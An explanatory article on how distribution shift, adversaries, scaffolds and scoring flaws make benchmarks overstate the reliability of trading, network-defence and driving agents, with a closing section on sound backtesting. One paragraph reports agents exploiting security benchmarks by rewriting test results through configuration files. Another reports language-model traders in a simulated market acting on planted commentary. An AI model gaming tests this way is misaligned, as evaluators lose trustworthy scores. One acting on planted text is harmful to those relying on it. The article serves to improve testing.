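# Testing and preparing forecasting and planning agents for changing and hostile conditions in finance, cybersecurity and driving

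## How an agent's world can change

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, forecasts what will happen and acts towards a goal. Some agents trade shares, some defend computer networks against intruders, and some drive cars. They learn from records or simulations of a world that later changes. People and other agents also respond to what they do, and a few of those people gain when an agent fails. Whether an agent that did well in testing continues to do well depends on what changes afterwards, and a test that covers one kind of change can be worthless for another.

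### Forecasting, planning and benchmarks

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), describes the usual loop. The agent keeps an internal state, which is a running summary of what it has observed. It predicts its next state from its current state and latest action, then corrects the prediction when a new observation arrives. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, then picks the next action. The goal is expressed as a reward, a number attached to each step, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

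An agent's predictor is the learned part that estimates what is happening now or what will happen later. To plan, the agent compares the forecast consequences of possible actions. A trading agent might forecast that a share will rise 1% by the close, weigh that against the cost of the trade and the risk of a loss, and buy a little. A network-defence agent notices an odd login on an office computer, estimates the chance that an intruder will reach an important server from there, and decides whether to disconnect the computer. A driving agent forecasts that a car waiting in a side road may pull out, and compares braking now with holding its speed.

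Developers usually compare agents on a benchmark, a standard task with a fixed scoring rule. Scores are comparable only if every agent faces the same task, so a benchmark has to hold part of the world fixed. One benchmark for network defence is MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 machines in which the agent must keep an attacker away from a critical server. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of learned agents in cybersecurity, used MiniCAGE for several experiments.

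### Stationary does not mean calm

An environment is stationary if the same situation and the same action always lead to the same probabilities, whatever the date. In the notation of Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, this requires two equalities for every situation $s$, action $a$, next situation $s'$ and time $t$:

$$P_t(s' \mid s, a) = P_{t+1}(s' \mid s, a) \quad \text{and} \quad R_t(s, a) = R_{t+1}(s, a)$$

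The left-hand equality concerns what happens next, and the right-hand one concerns the reward.

A stationary world can still include chance and disaster. A road on which one driver in fifty brakes without warning is stationary as long as that proportion stays the same. Suppose that every trading day carries the same one in 10,000 chance of a crash that would ruin the agent. A test lasting 250 trading days, roughly a year, will miss the crash with probability $0.9999^{250}$, or about 97.5%. If the agent passes the test and meets the crash some years later, its owners would be wrong to conclude that the world had changed, because the daily chance of a crash stayed the same and the test was too short to be likely to include one.

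In a related argument, Lee and colleagues say that "black swans", rare events that carry very high risk, can occur even in an unchanging world, though people usually blame them on a changing one. This happens when people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The mathematical point is sound, but their main illustration, the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, is less convincing. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in the 72 hours before it, but for anyone trading with the bank, other investors' perceptions were part of the environment.

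Movement that follows a constant rule isn't a change in the relevant sense either. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. The environment changes if they start to move two cells at every step, or to move at random.

An agent can mistake its own ignorance for change. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that an environment may look non-stationary only because the agent perceives it imperfectly. For example, traffic at a junction would seem to change every afternoon to a driving agent without a clock, but if the agent also observed the time of day, the same traffic might look perfectly regular. Rush hour is also a simple anticipated change, one whose kind, timing or range people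 can state before it happens. Whether an environment is stationary therefore depends on how the situation is described, so it helps to know which description a developer has in mind.

### What shifts

Distribution shift is any difference between the probabilities under which an agent trained or took its tests and those it meets in use. Wibowo and colleagues locate the source of a shift in one or more of five places:

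- the situations in which the agent starts
- the way its sensors turn a situation into an observation
- the way its hardware and software carry out the policy
- the way the world responds to an action
- the way the reward follows from the result

They use the term only for cases where one of these mechanisms has changed. The broader definition also covers cases where an agent's own learning leads it into situations that are rare in its training data, and it is safer for judging reliability.

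Such a shift can be invisible. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent observes "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so anyone monitoring only the observations couldn't detect the shift until the agent moved.

For a predictor that sorts things into classes, such as "malware" and "harmless", a different division is more useful. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the right answer. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard definitions:

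- **Covariate shift**: the inputs $P(X)$ change, while the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ between inputs and answers stays the same. Snow covers the road, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
- **Prior probability shift**: the classes become more or less common, so $P(Y)$ changes, while each class looks as it did before. Attacks on a network become rarer, but not different.
- **Concept shift**: the relation between inputs and answers changes. News of a company's heavy spending used to come before a rise in its share price, and now it comes before a fall.

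Concept drift is a change over time in how inputs relate to answers. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any change in the joint probabilities of inputs and answers, and calls a change in how they relate "real drift". Drift can be abrupt, gradual (old and new patterns alternate for a while) or incremental (one pattern slowly turns into another).

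*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the divisions also overlap, because a change in how common the classes are can itself change how inputs relate to answers. As an invented example, suppose that a detector flags 90% of malware and 5% of harmless files, and that one file in ten is malware. Out of 1,000 files, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45, so two-thirds of its flags are right. If malware falls to one file in a hundred, the detector correctly flags 9 files and wrongly flags about 50, so only about 15% of its flags are right, although neither the detector nor the malware itself has changed. Accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5% to just under 95%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes more generally that accuracy and precision (the share of flags that are right) depend on how common the classes are,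 so a change in either score does not show that the predictor has got better or worse.

### Why it shifts

These definitions describe a change but not its cause, which matters at least as much when testing an agent. Four causes need separate treatment.

| Cause | Trading | Network defence | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift that nobody intends | Interest rates rise, and old links between share prices weaken | A software update alters what normal traffic looks like | Winter brings snow and early darkness |
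| Reactions of others to the agent | Other funds copy its trades, and the profit shrinks | Staff whose machines it keeps cutting off switch to personal laptops | Drivers learn that the car always yields, and pull out in front of it |
| Deliberate action by an adversary | A trader places fake orders to suggest demand | An intruder slows down to stay below the alarm threshold | Someone alters a road sign so that the car misreads it |
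| Change of goal | The owners now care more about avoiding losses than about large gains | A hospital now puts keeping its systems running above isolating every suspect machine | The operator now puts passengers' comfort above journey time |

An environment can react to the agent and still be stationary. If other drivers always brake when the car cuts in, their braking is part of how the environment responds. The environment stops being stationary if the drivers learn and change their responses. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on settings where several agents learn at once, explains that the same observed state and action can then lead to different outcome probabilities because the other agents have changed their strategies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's results can therefore get worse even if its own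 policy and the underlying environment stay the same. People can also react to a forecast before the agent acts on it. A forecast that changes the outcome it predicts is called a performative prediction.

An adversary is a party that chooses its behaviour to make the agent fail or to profit from its errors. An adaptive adversary also changes its behaviour after observing the agent or its defences. Even a switch between two simple attackers, neither of which adapts to the defender, can greatly worsen a defender's performance. McFadden and colleagues trained a MiniCAGE defender against an attacker that heads straight for the critical server. The defender scored −19.0 against that attacker, where zero is the best possible score, and −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. Part of this gap arises because the second attacker is harder to stop, and even a defender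 trained against it scored only −61.0. The effect of unfamiliarity is better measured by comparing −104.1 with −61.0, which is still a large loss.

An agent's goal can change even if nothing outside the agent does. The predictor may then be as accurate as before, but the reason for preferring the policy's actions no longer holds.

### What the cause means for a tester

Drift is the easiest of the four to test for, because testers can sample it. They can estimate how well the agent will do by testing it on data from later months, other cities or other networks. The estimate is fair as long as future drift resembles the drift in the sample.

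That reasoning fails when there is an adversary. Suppose a malware detector stops 99.9% of variants that turn up at random. An attacker who can try variants against the detector needs about a thousand attempts, on average, to find one that gets through, and can then use that one every time. The detector's average score is the same in both cases, but that score is nearly useless against the attacker. The tester needs to know how much effort it takes to find a variant that gets through, and can learn that only by searching for one.

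Testers should not always assume the worst. *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) observes that researchers often evaluate machine learning by assuming either that the future will match the past, which is too optimistic for many real problems, or that it will change adversarially, which is too pessimistic for them. A driving agent that expected every pedestrian to leap into the road, for example, would be too cautious to drive.

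To test how an agent handles other parties' reactions, the tester needs a setup in which those parties can respond to the agent, which a recording cannot provide. When the agent's goal changes, its past success is poor evidence that it will meet the new goal. For example, ten years of excellent returns are poor evidence that a trading agent can keep losses small, because it wasn't scored on that. The old data may still be useful, but the tester has to rescore the agent's decisions under the new goal.

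McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on cybersecurity agents and found that 23 did nothing effective about the changes inherent in their task. The most common omission was change in the behaviour of other actors; for example, the attacker might never vary. A method that handles one kind of change well may not handle others as well. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which part of the environment changed, and that no single method was best in every case.

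### A hard case: the crash that everyone joins

Real events can span more than one row of the table. In August 2007 a number of hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suffered sudden, heavy losses. The hypothesis in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) is that one or more large portfolios were sold off in a hurry, perhaps because losses on credit investments had led lenders to demand more collateral. The selling moved prices, and other funds deepened the losses by cutting their own risk in response. In the journal version of the paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated a simple strategy of standing ready to buy and sell. It lost significantly in the week of 6 August but made money before and after, so it would have passed a test on the weeks either side.

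For a fund that happened to hold similar shares, the initial sale was drift, because it had nothing to do with that fund and the hypothesis does not assume an adversary. The selling that followed was reaction. The fund's goal arguably changed too, since a fund under pressure stops seeking returns and starts cutting risk.

Similar models can make such an episode worse, and the reason is statistical. When many traders make independent errors, the errors largely cancel. When they make the same error, they don't. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this through the variance of the average error of $N$ traders:

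$$\frac{(1-\bar\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one trader's error, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between traders. A trader's error is the part of its action that the gap between price and true value does not explain. As the number of traders, $N$, grows, the left-hand term vanishes but the right-hand term remains. Across seven language models and 64 trading scenarios, the variance for a single model was 0.021, and averaging could not reduce it below 0.010.

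In a simulated market, more language-model traders brought the price closer to the true value, as long as the information about that value was accurate. The researchers then gave every trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the traders to act on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures how readily they follow instructions. The market also had only one asset and one family of models at a time. The experiment shows that the mechanism can distort prices, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in real markets.

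The cause depends on who wrote the commentary. If honest analysts got it wrong, the traders are facing drift, made worse by one another's reactions. If someone planted it to profit from the fall, they are facing an adversary. The losses would be identical, and the same simulation could measure them, but the two cases differ in how likely they are. A tester can estimate the frequency of honest mistakes from history, whereas people will plant false commentary whenever it is profitable.

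Similar holdings can be enough to spread a loss among funds, whatever models the funds use. In October 2026 an index of funds that aim to be independent of the market lost 2.48%, its worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, attributes the month's hedge-fund losses to crowded technology holdings, geopolitical shocks and volatile credit markets. Some large funds made money.

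It can also be hard to tell a reaction from an attack when there is no crash. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Such speculators would be adversaries to a trend-following agent because they profit from its errors, even if no person had set out to attack it. A tester who classed them as ordinary market participants and replayed their past trades would miss the danger. The test would have to let the speculators keep learning while the agent trades against them.

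## Finding what a benchmark holds fixed

People deciding whether to rely on an agent usually start with a score from a test that somebody else ran. Suppose a vendor reports that its detector, which sorts files on a company network into malicious and harmless, is right 93% of the time. The first task is to audit that figure by finding out what stayed the same throughout the test and whether it will stay the same in use. Holding a condition fixed is a fault only if that condition changes where the buyer uses the detector.

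### Questions for an audit

- From what dates do the data come? An auditor needs the dates of the test cases and also the agent's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing. If the cases are older than the cutoff, the agent may simply remember the answers. Backtests, which replay past data as if the period were the present, can suffer from a related fault, look-ahead: the use of information that did not exist at the moment of the decision.
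- Can other parties react to the agent? They cannot in an open-loop test, which compares the agent's output with a recording. They may be able to in a closed-loop test, where the agent's actions determine what it meets next.
- Does the opponent follow a script? The MiniCAGE defender that McFadden and colleagues trained against one scripted attacker did far worse against another.
- Is the goal fixed, and is it the buyer's goal? A network-defence agent can stop nearly every intrusion by disconnecting half the office.
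- How many runs did the testers make, and did they report the mean, the best or the worst?

Research from 2026 adds the questions of how much the software around the agent contributed to the result and whether the agent could access the answers or the scoring. If a vendor can't answer one of these questions, it is safest to assume that the test held that element fixed or was run only once.

### Why fixed tests tend to overstate reliability

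The usual argument has four premises:

1. A score is an average over the conditions of the test.
2. The developers trained the agent to do well under those conditions, or picked it from several candidates because it did.
3. The conditions of use differ from those of the test.
4. The differences fall mostly where the agent is weaker.

If all four hold, the agent will do worse in use than its score suggests.

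The first premise is close to a definition, but it is easy to forget how much an average can hide. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of 50 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis between 2021 and 2024. Their crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so that figure may well be noise. But anyone who applied the average to San Francisco would have expected about half as many crashes as the study found there.

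The second premise holds even if nobody trained the agent on the test, because picking the top scorer is enough. Suppose ten equally good agents each take a test once, and luck moves each score by a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports roughly that much variation for agents that repair software. If the luck follows a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 2.3 points above the level the agents share. A buyer who picks the top scorer should expect it to perform at that shared level afterwards.

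Few people would dispute the third premise. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which can be false. There are two good reasons to believe it: a learned predictor is usually less accurate in conditions unlike those in its training data, and an adversary looks for such weaknesses. But ordinary drift, such as a change in the weather or in interest rates, can just as well make the agent's work easier.

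The main objection is that a hostile test can understate reliability. An agent tested mostly on storms or attacks will score low, but it may then be deployed somewhere calmer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer in the same city. In their illustrative figures, the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. The conditions of use differ from those of the test, as the third premise requires, but they are easier for the car.

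The conclusion fails when difficult cases become rarer in use, or when the agent handles the new cases as well as it handles the old ones. It is much better supported when there is an adversary.

### How large the gap can be

There is a limit to how far a score can mislead, in either direction. Give each case a loss between 0 and 1, for example 0 if the detector is right and 1 if it is wrong. Let $P$ stand for the probabilities of cases in the test and $Q$ for those in use. Their total variation distance, in the definition that the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any one event $A$:

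$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \big( P(A) - Q(A) \big)$$

The gap in average loss $\ell$ can be no larger than this distance:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\big| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The proof uses a lemma from *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), which bounds the gap between the two averages of any bounded quantity $f$ by $2\max|f|$ times the total variation distance. Subtracting one half from the loss moves both averages by the same amount, so the gap is unchanged. The shifted loss lies between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, so $2\max|f|$ is at most 1 and the gap is at most the total variation distance.

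Now take the vendor's detector and suppose, as an invented example, that it is right on 95% of familiar cases and 55% of new ones. If 5% of the test cases are new, its score is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.55 = 0.93$$

If 40% of the cases in use are new, its accuracy there is

$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.79$$

The detector is the same in both calculations. If the mix of cases within each group also stays the same, the total variation distance is $0.40 - 0.05 = 0.35$, so the bound allows accuracy to fall by up to 35 points. The actual fall is 14 points, which is the change in the share of new cases (0.35) times the difference in accuracy between the groups (0.40). A fall of 35 points would require a detector that was always right on familiar cases and always wrong on new ones, and an adversary has a strong incentive to cause something close to that. If the test had contained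 40% new cases and the company's network only 5%, the test score would have been 14 points lower than the detector's accuracy on the network.

Auditors will rarely know the total variation distance, which is very hard to estimate for something as complicated as traffic. The bound is still useful as a rule of thumb. If an auditor can argue that 90% of use looks just like the test, the score can be off by at most 10 points, whatever happens in the other 10%.

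This is less reassuring for an agent that acts many times in a row, because small differences add up. The same 2025 paper shows that the total variation distance over $B$ independent draws can be as much as $B$ times the distance for one draw. If the distance at each step is 0.1%, the bound for a 500-step episode is 50%.

### What a clean record proves

Some agents fail so rarely that the test contains no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

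$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, known as the rule of three, to surgeons with results from more than 30 operations. At that level of confidence, a surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but can't rule out a rate of 2%.

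*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule, to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

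In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. The objection to the time is fair, but a larger fleet doesn't reduce the number of miles required.

Serious injuries are more frequent than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to say something about them. By its own count, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In three areas it had no crash with a serious injury or worse, and the rule of three gives these bounds:

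| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | 95% upper bound, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The observed rate is zero in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is strong evidence that the cars do better than human drivers in Los Angeles, and just enough evidence to conclude the same in Austin. It is not enough in Atlanta, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of a zero rate over the distance driven there.

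All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the failure probability stays the same. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, make this assumption for a monitor that decides, moment by moment, whether to overrule a car's planned move. They restrict it to a stable pattern of operation, such as one software version in dry daytime city traffic, and call it approximate at best, since successive decisions may depend on one another. If a monitor checks the same parked lorry ten times a second, a minute yields 600 trials but little more evidence than a single trial would. Salako and Muhammad also show that records which count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

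The effect of a change in conditions or software is visible in the formula. Suppose that $m$ clean trials came before the change, with failure probability $p_A$, and $k$ came after it, with failure probability $p_B$. The chance of the whole record is

$$(1-p_A)^m \, (1-p_B)^k$$

Unless the assessor has some reason to link the two probabilities, the $m$ older trials are evidence only about $p_A$, and the bound on $p_B$ is $3/k$ however large $m$ is. If an agent has 900 clean trials before an update and 100 after, the bound on $p_B$ is 3%, not the 0.3% that pooling all 1,000 trials would give.

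There is often a reason to link the old and new conditions, and then the older trials provide some evidence about the new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how much for a car moved from winter to summer. Their assessor starts out 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. They then calculate the lowest confidence, across all prior beliefs that fit those statements, that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to about 89.9%, so the winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's doubts about the link limit how much it can raise confidence.

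Even slight doubt about whether a new environment is as safe as the tested one can substantially increase the testing needed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao and colleagues (2020) considered a car with 69 million fatality-free miles in one city and an assessor who already had some confidence in its safety. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, those miles are enough to support a claim that the car matches the human fatality rate there. If the assessor is only 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles.

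Such a link is harder to defend after the software changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests of the same software version. It says that carrying evidence over from another version is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because people cannot explain well enough how the models work. Waymo judges each software release through a separate safety process and uses its crash record as a check afterwards. It also notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, so its clean record in Los Angeles is not evidence that it would drive safely through a winter in Minneapolis.

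Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, accepts that the rule of three's assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a safety claim goes beyond the evidence even when every past mile counts in full, we can reject it without arguing about changing conditions.

### The scaffold, the scorer and luck

Many newer agents combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that tracks the task, gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. A benchmark that uses one scaffold throughout may measure the scaffold rather than the model.

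Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, where an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled the retries, the duplicates and the submission, so the models had almost nothing to decide. The scorer checked whether a submission had the right form, and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

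Both the scaffold and the scorer had to be fixed. The researchers ran seven models on one task, five times with each combination of scaffold and scorer. With the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical data, so even a scorer that checked the records against the truth could not separate them. With the repaired scaffold, the models did the work themselves, but the original scorer gave one model 0.523 out of 1 for entirely wrong submissions. With both repairs, the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

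In a wider test of five tasks, GPT-5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same mean score (0.930 and 0.924), but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 while Claude Haiku's scored 0.787. Someone choosing an agent to run unattended would probably prefer Claude Haiku, but could not see the reason from the means alone.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the scaffold on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, which moved one model's score by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking. This result is only suggestive, because they tried each combination on only 15 tasks, once per task, and the noise was about as large as the effect.

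A larger analysis makes the same point better. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied 22 agent benchmarks and asked how far a ranking reflects lasting differences between models. Their measure runs from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{T} + \dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{S} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{T S}}$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models. $V_{\text{task}}$ and $V_{\text{scaffold}}$ are the variances due to some models suiting particular tasks or particular scaffolds, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance, and $T$ and $S$ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except $V_{\text{scaffold}}/S$, which shrinks only if the testers try more scaffolds. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the measure by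 at most 0.097.

A similar measure ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems (a model together with its scaffold) and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone. A buyer can therefore put some trust in a system's rank, at least on tasks of that kind, when using exactly the system that the testers ran, but not when putting the same model into in-house software.

Benchmark scores also vary by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts at 500 software-repair tasks, with ten runs of each set-up. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores varied even at "temperature 0", a setting that in theory removes randomness from a model's output. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 15.5% figure is the most relevant for a network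 defender facing an intruder who can keep trying.

They recommend calculating in advance how many runs a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the usual formula gives about nine runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. An agent's total score can also stay steady while its results on individual tests vary. In *AgentLens* (2026), the total scores from five runs of one coding agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

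Running an agent a thousand times against the same attacker gives a very precise estimate of how well it does against that attacker, but not of how well it would do against a different one.

### Tests that go out of date

Security benchmarks become outdated especially fast. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out that intrusion-detection datasets stayed in wide use for over a decade, although they were obsolete within two years of release. They expect the same of current benchmarks such as CyberGym, a fixed set of 1,507 software vulnerabilities. As vendors repair the old flaws and attackers turn to new kinds, success on the old ones becomes less relevant. Published explanations of the old flaws also enter training data, so scores rise without any gain in skill. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes how a forecasting task becomes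 a test of memory once a model's training cutoff is later than the event.

The obvious remedy is to score old and new cases separately. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in Java programs, divides its test cases at each model's cutoff, and users are expected to report the score on the later cases as well as the overall one. But there may be very few later cases. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had only three distinct vulnerabilities from after the tested models' cutoffs, far too few for a percentage to be very informative.

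*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) soundly separates development data from test data. Its researchers wrote detection rules from 229 security advisories published before 1 April 2026. After finalizing the rules, they collected 217 later advisories and tested the rules on them once.

Older problems do not always inflate a benchmark's scores. *InteractBench* (2026), a set of programming problems, left out older problems year by year and found no sudden drop in score for any of six models. This check would miss a leak spread evenly over the years, but it still suggests that not every old test is worthless.

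The agent can also change while the test stays the same. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on agents that probe systems for weaknesses, warns that a company hosting a model may update it without the tester's knowledge. If one agent took the test in March and another in June, a difference in their scores may come from such an update. Testers should therefore run both agents at the same time.

Security agents pose a further problem because they are tested on finding weaknesses, and the benchmark may have some. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents exploited every task in some well-known benchmarks, for instance by rewriting test results through configuration files. They suggest planting hidden random values where an agent has no legitimate reason to look, and distrusting the score of any agent that reproduces one. They also suggest paying for an attack on the benchmark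 before using it. If an agent told to cheat fails on a budget of, say, $10,000, and legitimate solutions cost less than that, a high score is more likely to reflect skill.

One proposal for keeping security benchmarks current is to change their tasks as real systems change, much as a consumer price index updates its basket of goods. Because this makes scores from different years hard to compare, the proposal combines a stable set of tasks for comparison over time with a live set drawn from recent disclosures. An agent that does well on the stable set and badly on the live one may have memorised the stable set, or the newer tasks may be harder. Testers can find out which by giving both sets to an agent whose training cutoff is earlier than either.

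## Testing trading agents on a future they cannot know

A backtest can run a trading agent through a year of decisions without taking a year, so it is usually the agent's first test. But because that year has already happened, information about what happened next can reach the agent through misdated news, a software fault or its language model's memory. An agent without this information can still show a good return because the market rose or the agent was lucky. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a benchmark called rta-bench-1 to tell these explanations apart.

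### The steps of a sound test

Most of the steps below come from rta-bench-1:

1. Give every input a timestamp, and show the agent only what was public at the moment of the decision.
2. Fill each order at the next price the agent could really have got, and charge trading costs.
3. Test on dates after the model's training cutoff, and report results from earlier dates separately.
4. On earlier dates, hide company names and dates from the agent, and ask the model directly what it remembers.
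5. Run the same agent several times with different random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices).
6. Split the return into exposure and alpha. Exposure is what the agent earns by holding the market or a common style of stock, and alpha is the part that exposure does not explain.
7. Compare the agent's purchases and sales with random ones on the same days.
8. Choose the shares, the prompt and the settings before looking at the test period.

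*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong without the eighth step. The risk setting for FinMem, an early trading agent built on a language model, was chosen because it produced the highest return during the test itself.

Few published tests go this far. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies. None of the 14 they could judge on timing fully documented when its inputs became available and how signals turned into trades. Of 16 studies, 11 disclosed nothing about what the model might have memorized. The reviewers picked the studies by hand, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found that 50 of 80 studies reported splitting their data in time order and 47 reported trading costs.

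Letting an agent build its own backtest is also unwise. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents had to find out what strategy a simulated investor wanted and backtest it. Only 14 of 120 sessions produced the right strategy without using future data, and none of those 14 delivered trades that reproduced the reported returns.

### News that arrives after the close

The US stock market normally closes at 16:00 New York time, and companies often release results just afterwards. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so they pair a 16:05 headline with the 16:00 closing price. Suppose a share closes at $100, good results come out at 16:05, and the share opens the next day at $104 and closes at $103.90. The faulty backtest buys at $100, sells at $103.90 and records a gain of 3.9%. A real trader would have paid $104 and lost about 0.1%.

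Wang measured the effect with a simple rule on data from 2026. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat forecasts or raised its outlook, and bets against the share after a miss or a cut. When Wang matched news to prices by date and measured each trade from one market close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.320%) per trade over 444 trades. When Wang used the publication time instead and started each trade at the next market open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade over 458 trades.

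The difference comes from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. They earned 103.0 basis points each under the date join and lost 8.3 each under the correct join. If each headline led to one trade, the other 266 trades lost about 15 basis points each even in the faulty backtest, so the late headlines produced all of its profit.

The comparison changes both what the rule knows and the price at which it trades. In a separate experiment with language-model agents, Wang changed only what the agents knew. They saw the evening's headlines before deciding, but their orders still went through at the next morning's price. Their decisions beat the index fund by 0.02% over five days, while those of agents without the early headlines trailed it by 0.04%, which is no measurable difference. A date join therefore distorts results mostly when the backtest also lets the agent trade at the old price.

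Other leaks are harder to spot, such as a time-zone error that shows each headline four hours early. To test for them, rta-bench-1 takes a recorded run, replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, and rebuilds what the agent saw up to that day. If anything the agent saw is now different, the original run was showing it information from the future.

Wang tested the check by planting four kinds of leak. When the chosen days fell at fixed points in the period, the check missed three of the four kinds in 2026. Those leaks last less than a day, so the check can detect them only if the agent makes a decision on the chosen day, and these agents made decisions every fifth trading day. When Wang chose decision days instead, the check caught all 48 planted leaks.

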